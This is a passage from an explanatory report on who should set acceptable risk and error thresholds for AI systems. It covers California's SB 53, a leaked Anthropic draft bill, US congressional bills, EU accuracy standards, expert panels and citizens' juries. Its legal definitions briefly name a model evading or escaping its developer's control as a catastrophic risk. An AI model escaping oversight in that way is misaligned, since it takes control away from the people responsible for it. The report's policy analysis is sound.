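Deciding case by case lets the FDA consider who will use a device and what happens after an error. It also requires expert staff, clinical trials and a clearly defined use. A general-purpose chatbot has thousands of uses, so the FDA's method would work better for particular medical products based on the chatbot than for the underlying model.

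### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

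The definition gives a figure for severity but none for how likely the harm must be before the risk is "material". A one in ten chance of 60 deaths and a one in a million chance both involve more than 50 deaths. The harm must also come from one incident, so if a chatbot gave wrong drug doses that killed 60 people in 60 hospitals, the definition would not be met, even if the chatbot was clearly responsible.

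SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use. They must also publish their reasons for any material change to the framework. The law doesn't ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company planning to raise $60 billion.

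*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind this design. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The state has chosen which harms matter most, and its law makes a company's voluntary policy enforceable in court, but each company still decides what risk it will accept. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

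### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, the news site Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft used figures similar to California's for a much more consequential purpose, deciding when the government could block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

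Independent evaluators would check the models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court.

Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and the risks of automated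 AI research.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm from failing to block it. In the earlier cost calculation, these are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost $2 billion and releasing a dangerous one would cost $100 billion. If the court counted both costs, it should block the model when the probability of disaster is above 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%. If it counted only the first, it would never block anything. A sensible judge would probably consider both, but the word "imminent" might still require a probability far above 2%.

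Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Hashim describes it as a target of "a capricious executive branch", and a judge can stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. The draft could have provided that protection while still requiring the judge to weigh both kinds of error.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. The promised revision did not cover the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

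### What a trigger permits

Some readers took the figures to mean that harm below them is acceptable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people apparently wasn't really a problem. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, rejects this reading, arguing that setting a condition for using one government power doesn't make smaller harms acceptable.

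Neely is right about triggers in general. If a hospital must close a ward when more than five patients catch an infection, it has not decided that five infections are fine. Even below that number, it still has to clean the ward, and a patient who falls ill through its negligence can still sue. Similarly, SB 53 doesn't treat the risk of a model killing 40 people as catastrophic, but its definition doesn't make such a model lawful.

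The distinction is weaker if a law also removes the other means of preventing smaller harms. Anthropic's draft would have barred every other federal agency from suspending a model, and it aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. If officials expected a model to help with a cyberattack that would kill 40 people, there might have been no one with the power to suspend it beforehand, even though the threshold would not have made those deaths acceptable.

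### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December, Congress had three more ambitious bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would decide what counts as safe.

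| Bill | Who sets the standard | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve each advanced model before release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government sets safety standards that models must meet | Government evaluators inside the companies |

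Approval under the MONITOR Act would resemble the FDA's process, except that it would cover a model with thousands of uses. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards a public threshold, because officials would write the standard and test whether models met it. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require companies to "specify" limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to stay within them. That wording may let companies choose the initial limits, even in the strictest of the three bills.

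The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with formal support from both parties, although it has just one Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### Advantages and weaknesses of government thresholds

The main argument for a government threshold is that companies shouldn't decide how much danger other people face. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). A legislature also represents people who will never use a model but might be harmed by an attack the model made possible, and it can enforce its decision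 with fines and court orders.

Legislatures often don't set the threshold themselves. EU lawmakers debated the AI Act for three years and left the accuracy level to companies, while Californian lawmakers didn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. There are some good reasons for this, since a parliament can't choose a suitable sensitivity for every medical device, and a number that suits a melanoma program would be useless for a system that marks exams. But it means that the public's representatives have approved the procedure without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

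Legislation is also slow. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By comparison, Anthropic changed its own policy five times between February and July. A legislature can partly solve this problem by setting the goal in statute and letting an agency revise the numbers, as Congress has done with the FDA.

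But an agency needs people who can judge the evidence. The AI Office was still recruiting when it began enforcing the rules, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It can call on 60 independent experts, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says their panel had only recently held its first meeting. Governments compete with the companies they regulate to hire such people. Of the writers and advisers behind the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services.

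Companies can also influence a threshold before it becomes law. Neely warns that a regulated company tends to set a threshold it can meet. Anthropic's knowledge was useful, and lawmakers could reject its draft, but the draft was confidential until somebody leaked it. Critics then found its weaknesses within days, which they could not have done without the leak. Lawmakers would get this scrutiny every time if they published the drafts that companies send them.

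A government can also restrict AI models without stating a threshold. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. In October, the legal publication Lawfare described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach official.

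Such discretion lets officials act quickly, which matters if a model is about to cause a disaster. But a company can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer. The FDA also has wide discretion, but it publishes summaries that give a device's test results and the reasons for authorising it. An AI regulator could do the same after an emergency order, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

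## Thresholds set by expert panels and standards bodies

Governments often leave the difficult task of setting thresholds to specialists. The FDA consults advisory panels, and the European Commission has asked standards bodies to turn the AI Act's general duties into technical requirements. Experts usually know much more than legislators about how systems fail, but they still need a way to turn that knowledge into a threshold, a problem examination boards have faced for decades.

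### The Angoff method

A licensing exam needs a pass mark that separates people who are safe to practise from those who aren't. William Angoff, an American specialist in educational testing, described one way to set it in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. Each panellist then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. If there are *I* questions and *J* panellists, and $p_{ij}$ is panellist *j*'s estimate for question *i*, the pass mark is the average of all the estimates:

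$$\frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_{ij}$$

Suppose three senior nurses set the pass mark for a four-question test on drug doses.

| Question | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 | Panellist 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dose on a label | 90% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| Convert milligrams to millilitres | 70% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Adjust a dose for a child's weight | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
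| Spot a dangerous drug interaction | 40% | 55% | 30% | 42% |
| Pass mark | 65% | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Real panels are usually larger. Their members often discuss their estimates, look at how past candidates did and then revise them.

Even so, panels can disagree. In 2006, Boursicot, Roberts and Pell reported an experiment in which staff at five British medical schools used the method to set pass marks for the same six parts of a practical exam. The pass marks varied widely, so the same performance could pass at one school and fail at another.

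Small differences in the pass mark matter because many candidates score close to it. If the pass marks panellists propose have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of a ten-person panel will typically be about 3 points away from the average of a very large one. Suppose candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 8. Raising the pass mark from 65 to 68 would increase the share who fail from 19% to 31%.

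A larger panel reduces this chance variation but doesn't correct a mistake that all the panellists share. For example, senior nurses who have converted units every day for 20 years may all forget how hard the task is for a beginner.

### What "barely competent" could mean for an AI system

So far, Angoff's method seems to have affected AI mainly through pass marks meant for people. Panels using versions of the method help set the pass marks for the three exams American doctors take to get a licence. In 2023, Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had performed at or near the pass mark, roughly 60%, on all three. Newer models do far better, but a high score on such an exam is still weak evidence that a model is fit to practise.

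An exam's pass mark doesn't establish what error rate is acceptable at work. The nurses in the example would pass a candidate who got 35% of the questions wrong, but no hospital would accept software that got 35% of its doses wrong. The exam can allow more errors because it deliberately includes hard questions and a new nurse will be supervised.

Examiners also rely on the fact that related skills tend to go together in people. A nurse who can spot a rare drug interaction can almost certainly read a label, so examiners can infer a lot from a few questions. Language models have less predictable gaps, as Kelly and colleagues found when they tested leading models on questions that most people find easy. A model could pass the nurses' test because it got every drug interaction right, yet still misread one label in ten.

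A panel would therefore need to define the borderline case differently. It could use the weakest system that would leave patients no worse off than they are now, or the weakest one whose mistakes the pharmacist would reliably catch. These definitions can lead to very different thresholds. If nurses currently get 1% of doses wrong and a pharmacist catches 90% of errors, the first definition allows an error rate of 1% before checking. The second allows only 0.1% if the hospital wants no more than one wrong dose in 10,000 to reach a patient.

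The panel would also have to answer a different question. Examiners estimate how a barely competent person would do because they can't test this imaginary candidate. Testers can measure how often an actual AI system answers each question correctly, so they need the panel to decide how often it should. Panellists might allow one error in 1,000 on labels and one in 100 on interactions that a pharmacist always checks. The system should have to meet each limit separately, so that it couldn't make up for misread labels by being good at interactions.

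Angoff's method would still be useful here because it makes panellists consider specific tasks before they choose an overall number and records where they disagree. But unlike estimating how well a borderline nurse converts units, deciding how many conversion errors patients should bear is not a factual question.

### The European standard on accuracy

An industry consortium can publish its own grades, as MLCommons did with AILuminate, but a European harmonised standard can have legal effects. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the law. Companies may still show compliance in another way.

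Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing most of the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. About 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The experts draft a standard, but CEN and CENELEC's 34 national members vote on it. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national member, and the members then normally hold a formal vote. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials observe the committee's work without a vote. They advise on the law but can't dictate the technical content. The Commission can refuse to give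 a finished standard legal effect, and governments and the European Parliament can object to one later.

#### A late start for accuracy

The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that the committee has since given that number to a transparency standard. Accuracy is now prEN 18229-4 and robustness prEN 18229-5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the record of the accuracy project kept by the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The date probably marks the formal split, since work on the combined standard had begun earlier.

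Other standards are further ahead. A draft on logging went out for enquiry in May 2026. The standard on quality management has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company can now follow a recognised standard for managing quality, but not for how accurate its products must be.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) had hoped to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. To speed up the work, they asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed publication without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The accuracy standard will almost certainly still miss the target.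 Its drafters have about a year before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027, and the enquiry and the Commission's review must also fit into that time.

#### Why it will probably prescribe a procedure

The accuracy standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector (StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*), so no single error rate could suit every system it covers.

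Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give two further reasons to expect few numerical thresholds. European standards bodies typically avoid hard questions of value, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across fields. The European standard should explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document. International standards on software testing also concentrate on procedure. Narrower standards are on the way, including one on evaluating computer vision, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that these will settle the value choices either.

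Under the Commission's own checklist, standards should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests should be reproducible. But a standard could meet both criteria without stating a threshold. For example, it could ensure that two laboratories measured the same sensitivity for a melanoma program, say 85%, without specifying whether 85% was enough to pass.

That would still be an improvement, because companies could no longer pass by choosing a flattering test. A technical committee also has good reason not to decide how many missed cancers are tolerable. But if it leaves the question open, the company selling the program will decide again, with a weaker claim to do so than the committee has. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to write any.

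### Industry's weight in the committee

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that a committee task group launched in March 2025. The committee's structure also partly supports the Commission's case, because an association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk management and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

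The questionnaire doesn't settle the dispute, though, because it counts people rather than how much of the text they write, and an "independent" may have clients in the industry. Outsiders also can't check the figures against experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Money probably matters more than the number of seats. In a presentation at a CEN and CENELEC (2026) seminar, the trade union confederation complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. It can give an opinion on drafts, a right it described as having "limited teeth", but it has no vote, and it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 national bodies that vote. The EU gives it about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, which would be less than €11,000 per national body even if it spent everything on AI. A large technology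 company can pay engineers to attend meetings for years. The fast-track procedure may increase this advantage, since the people already active in the committee are likely to be those whose employers could afford to send them.

The Commission requires members of its own expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would keep out companies that supply AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against excluding those companies' engineers, but not against publishing who employs them. The committee's code of conduct currently restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

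In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to increase civil society's participation, but encouraged it to press standards bodies for more transparency (summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

### A survey of experts on who should decide

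Experts mostly don't want companies or governments to set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between September and October 2024, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. The table shows their average scores for five ways of setting thresholds.

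| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |

The panels in the last row would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Adding the last three groups made a large difference, since governments and companies alone scored close to zero. That score could mean that most experts were indifferent or that they were split.

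The experts surveyed agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a score of 1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They preferred that accredited third parties (1.28), rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79), check whether a system had exceeded a threshold.

The participants were less enthusiastic about input from ordinary people. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43 as a source of advice, followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and the public (0.66). Some participants worried that the public, including affected people, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. Of nine ways to justify a risk threshold, basing it on people's preferences seems to have had the least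 support, well behind basing it on expert opinion.

These preferences, including the group's preference for academic advice above all, partly reflect who was in the sample. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and 111 were AI researchers from outside that network. Among participants who gave their details, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society. Nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 65% were men.

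A different mix of participants could have produced different results. Private-sector participants were roughly neutral (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while the others tended to agree (0.70). The overall average was 0.54, but it would have been about 0.31 if half the sample had come from the private sector. A stakeholder panel would face the same problem, because whoever allocates the seats influences the result.

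The survey was also specifically about advanced general-purpose AI, and it defined a threshold as a point above which a system needs extra safeguards. Its results are therefore better evidence about the limits in companies' safety frameworks than about pass marks for medical devices.

#### The public consultation

Alongside the survey, a consultation with six open questions ran on the OECD's AI policy website from July to October 2024. It had 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Twelve stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed that of public consultation. Many wanted diverse groups to work together so that the industry couldn't capture its regulators. Participants agreed less on method, and one objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

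The consultation was open to anyone, but the organisers advertised it by email, on LinkedIn and in a blog post, and the first question was which publications on AI risk thresholds people had found useful. The answers came from people who already followed the subject, so they don't show what the general public thinks.

### The limits of expert authority

Being able to estimate how many melanomas a program will miss doesn't by itself give a dermatologist the right to decide how many misses other people must accept. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

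Medical expertise can't always settle which system is better. In the earlier melanoma example, System A misses fewer cancers and System B raises fewer false alarms, and they are equally good if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a panel of six dermatologists and six patients accepts all the test results. The dermatologists, who see how long other patients wait for appointments, consider a miss 60 times as bad, so they prefer B. The patients consider it 150 times as bad, so they prefer A. More medical knowledge wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because nobody has made a factual mistake.

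Defenders of expert panels can reply that somebody has to act before good data exist. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites cases in which regulators in radiology and food safety used expert consensus to set interim thresholds because experimental data were limited. Waiting for certainty about advanced AI would leave the public unprotected. This is a good reason to let experts propose a temporary limit, but their consensus can also reflect shared assumptions. Participants at a 2025 summit meeting on AI thresholds, who included AI developers and officials, warned against groupthink. Putting a risk into numbers can also hide the value judgements behind it, according to a blog post about the meeting on the OECD's AI policy website.

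A well-designed panel can reduce these problems by including people affected by the systems' errors as well as people who build the systems, and by publishing its members' employers and funding. Disclosure doesn't remove bias, but it lets readers check whether, for example, the lowest risk estimates all came from people who work for developers.

Balance alone is not enough. The panel of 12, with six dermatologists and six patients, would be deadlocked, and one more seat for either side would decide the outcome. Affected people also have different interests. Patients waiting for psoriasis treatment might side with the dermatologists, while people who have had melanoma might choose an even higher ratio than the other patients.

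The most useful reform is to make panels answer the factual and value questions separately. The panel would first estimate how many cancers each system would miss and how many false alarms it would raise, giving more weight to members with relevant expertise. Members would then say how bad they consider a miss compared with a false alarm, and a dermatologist's answer would count no more than a patient's. Readers could then see whether members disagreed about the evidence or about what mattered.

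The separation can't be perfect. The pathologists in Douglas's example had to make judgements about borderline slides before anyone could count the tumours, and a panel's estimates involve similar choices. But panellists can record how they handled borderline cases and show how much a different choice would have changed the estimate. Some of the relevant factual knowledge also isn't technical, such as patients' knowledge of what it is like to wait months for a result, or nurses' knowledge of which warnings they ignore at the end of a night shift.

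Separating the questions would also allow different people to answer them. Experts could publish the expected errors for a range of thresholds, and an accountable public body or a mini-public could then choose a threshold, since that choice doesn't require a medical degree.

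## Thresholds set through public deliberation

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to reflect the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies and the smaller citizens' juries are examples. Several mini-publics have considered AI, but none is known to have set a binding numerical threshold for an AI system. The closest evidence comes from two British citizens' juries that chose between systems with different levels of accuracy.

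### How a mini-public works

The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. The organisers sent these people a questionnaire and invited them to volunteer for four days of meetings. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing and available. A second lottery, weighted by age, sex, education and political views, led to a final group of 40.

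The weights matter because volunteers are unusual. About 49% of them had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire and 37.5% of the final group. But only one in 40 people invited was willing to come, and weighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured, such as enjoying public debate.

Members spent the first weekend learning about AI from specialists and politicians and choosing which issues to discuss. On the second, they worked in small groups, drafted proposals and settled disagreements by vote. When a mini-public has to decide a disputed question, its organisers usually also call experts who argue for opposite sides. Ideally, the authority that commissioned the mini-public then responds in public, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

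No authority had made the Swiss assembly such a promise. Its 20 proposals included a federal AI office and an independent body to audit good practice, but no acceptable error rate.

A poll, by contrast, records what people think before they have studied a question. In the Swiss questionnaire, 27% of respondents did not know who should be mainly responsible for governing AI. An open consultation, such as the OECD's, attracts people who already follow the subject. Members of a panel of affected people take part because they have a personal stake, and they don't have to resemble the wider population.

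### Accuracy against explanations in two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two juries of 18 people met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. The sponsors were the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester.

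Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the organisers recruited jurors through advertisements, mostly on a job website, rather than by a true lottery. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 36 who, as a group, roughly matched England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and whose views on automated decisions matched those in a national survey. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

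Jurors first heard from four experts. One explained the trade-off, one explained the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanations. The jurors then discussed four uses of AI in small groups and voted anonymously for one of three imaginary systems. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) gives each system's accuracy. The table shows the combined votes of the two juries.

| Use | System A (right 75% of the time, explains itself fully) | System B (right 85% of the time, explains itself partly) | System C (right 95% of the time, explains nothing) |
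|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Almost all jurors wanted the most accurate system for the two medical uses. They thought that a stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis and can hear the reasons later. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where all you need to know is that you won. For hiring and criminal justice, at least three-quarters of jurors chose a system with three or five times as many errors as System C. In hiring, they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve, and doubted that there was always one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

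A juror who chose System A over System C for offenders accepted 25 wrong decisions in every hundred instead of 5, and so thought a full explanation was worth at least 20 extra errors. A juror who chose C over B for strokes thought a partial explanation was worth fewer than 10 extra errors. A threshold based only on accuracy would therefore suit the hospital much better than the police.

However, the juries picked the best of three systems without having to say whether any was good enough to use, so they did not set a threshold. The accuracy figures also combined misses (dangerous offenders sent to rehabilitation) with false alarms (harmless offenders sent to court), so the errors of a system with 75% accuracy could be mostly one kind or mostly the other.

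The choice of witnesses may also explain some of the difference between uses. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supports people after strokes. For the other uses, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the votes.

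The juries' results informed guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The guidance advises organisations to consider the context when they explain AI decisions. Without the juries, the two bodies might have assumed that patients wanted what doctors want. In an earlier survey that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

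### Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample reflected the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted individually online and did not question experts or deliberate in groups, so the exercise was not a full mini-public.

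The participants decided which statements they supported, but the researchers made most of the other choices. They wrote 21 example statements to start the process and removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals they considered irrelevant. One removed proposal would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the researchers said the model could not do. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

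The researchers then had to choose how much agreement a statement needed. Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

This protects the smaller group. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement supported by 95% of one group and 70% of the other would fail with a score of 0.67, while a statement supported by 86% of both would pass with 0.74. If the first group were twice as large as the second, the first statement would still fail, even though it would have slightly more supporters overall.

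The researchers set that cut-off by counting 95 ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepting the highest-scoring public ideas until they also had 95. They wanted a list of similar length because it was more likely to work with the company's training methods. The public did not choose the cut-off, and it was not based on any theory of how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so a slightly lower cut-off would have let in many more.

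The model trained on the public's principles did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. One public principle came close to a rule about factual errors, favouring answers that give information only with high confidence that it is valid. Somebody would still have to decide what "high" means, for instance by setting a confidence target of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed.

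Anthropic also decided whether to use the results. It trained a research model on the public's list and later used one of the principles to train a model it released, as Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible*. The public had no part in writing the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself.

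### Advising and deciding

Companies can call many kinds of exercise democratic, so Ovadya and colleagues rank these exercises by how much power the organiser gives up. The table applies their six "Democracy Levels" to a hospital's limit on wrong drug doses.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Managers set the limit themselves |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Managers ask a jury for advice and interpret it as they like |
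| L2 | Specifies the decision | The jury's limit takes effect unless managers amend or veto it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The jury's limit takes effect if it is feasible and legal |
| L4 | Starts automatically | Any plan to use a new dosing system triggers a binding jury |
| L5 | Controls the process itself | A system of public bodies also decides when juries meet and how they work |

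Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment at L1, along with the forums in which Meta asked representative groups about AI. The British juries also belong at L1, because the ICO remained free to write its own guidance.

A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision by a badly informed or unrepresentative jury could do more harm than sound advice that managers were free to reject. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but its designers did not intend it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its power.

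They see a stronger case for giving up power when a decision burdens outsiders who can't reasonably opt out, and its effects are large enough to justify the expense. They list the safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as a possible example. Police searches using facial recognition would also qualify, but a tool for brainstorming novels would not.

L2 seems the best level for a first attempt at an error limit. If a jury chose a number that no test could verify, the authority could reject it, but only on grounds it had announced beforehand, and not simply because a supplier's product had failed.

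### From a ranking of harms to an error limit

A mini-public can have real power without doing the engineering. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, which requires time and judgement more than technical skill. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, because that takes specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

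For error limits, this means the public would choose the priorities and the outer bounds, and specialists would turn them into a test. Suppose a health service wants a chatbot to answer a million questions about medicines each year. An assembly ranks a hospital admission caused by a wrong answer as worse than a wasted appointment. To set limits, the assembly must also decide how much worse, say 200 times, and choose a maximum, say five admissions a year. If it allows the same total harm from wasted appointments, the maximum for those is 1,000 a year.

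| Step | Who decides or estimates | Questions about doses | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to limit | Assembly | Hospital admission | Wasted appointment |
| Most allowed per year | Assembly | 5 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers per case of harm | Medical researchers | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong answers allowed per year | Calculation | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Questions per year | Health service | 200,000 | 800,000 |
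| Highest acceptable error rate | Calculation | 0.5% | 1.25% |
| Test questions needed without an error, at 95% confidence | Testers | 598 | 239 |

Experts would still supply the figures in the third row, probably from experiments on how often patients act on wrong answers. A mistake in those figures would matter as much as a mistake by the assembly. If every 100 wrong answers about doses led to one admission, instead of every 200, the limit would have to be 0.25%.

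The assembly could address this uncertainty by telling the experts in advance whether to use their best estimate or a cautious one. It could also choose the confidence level, which is another judgement about risk. It would need to know that a stricter test might delay a useful chatbot, but not how to calculate a confidence bound.

### Technical knowledge and framing

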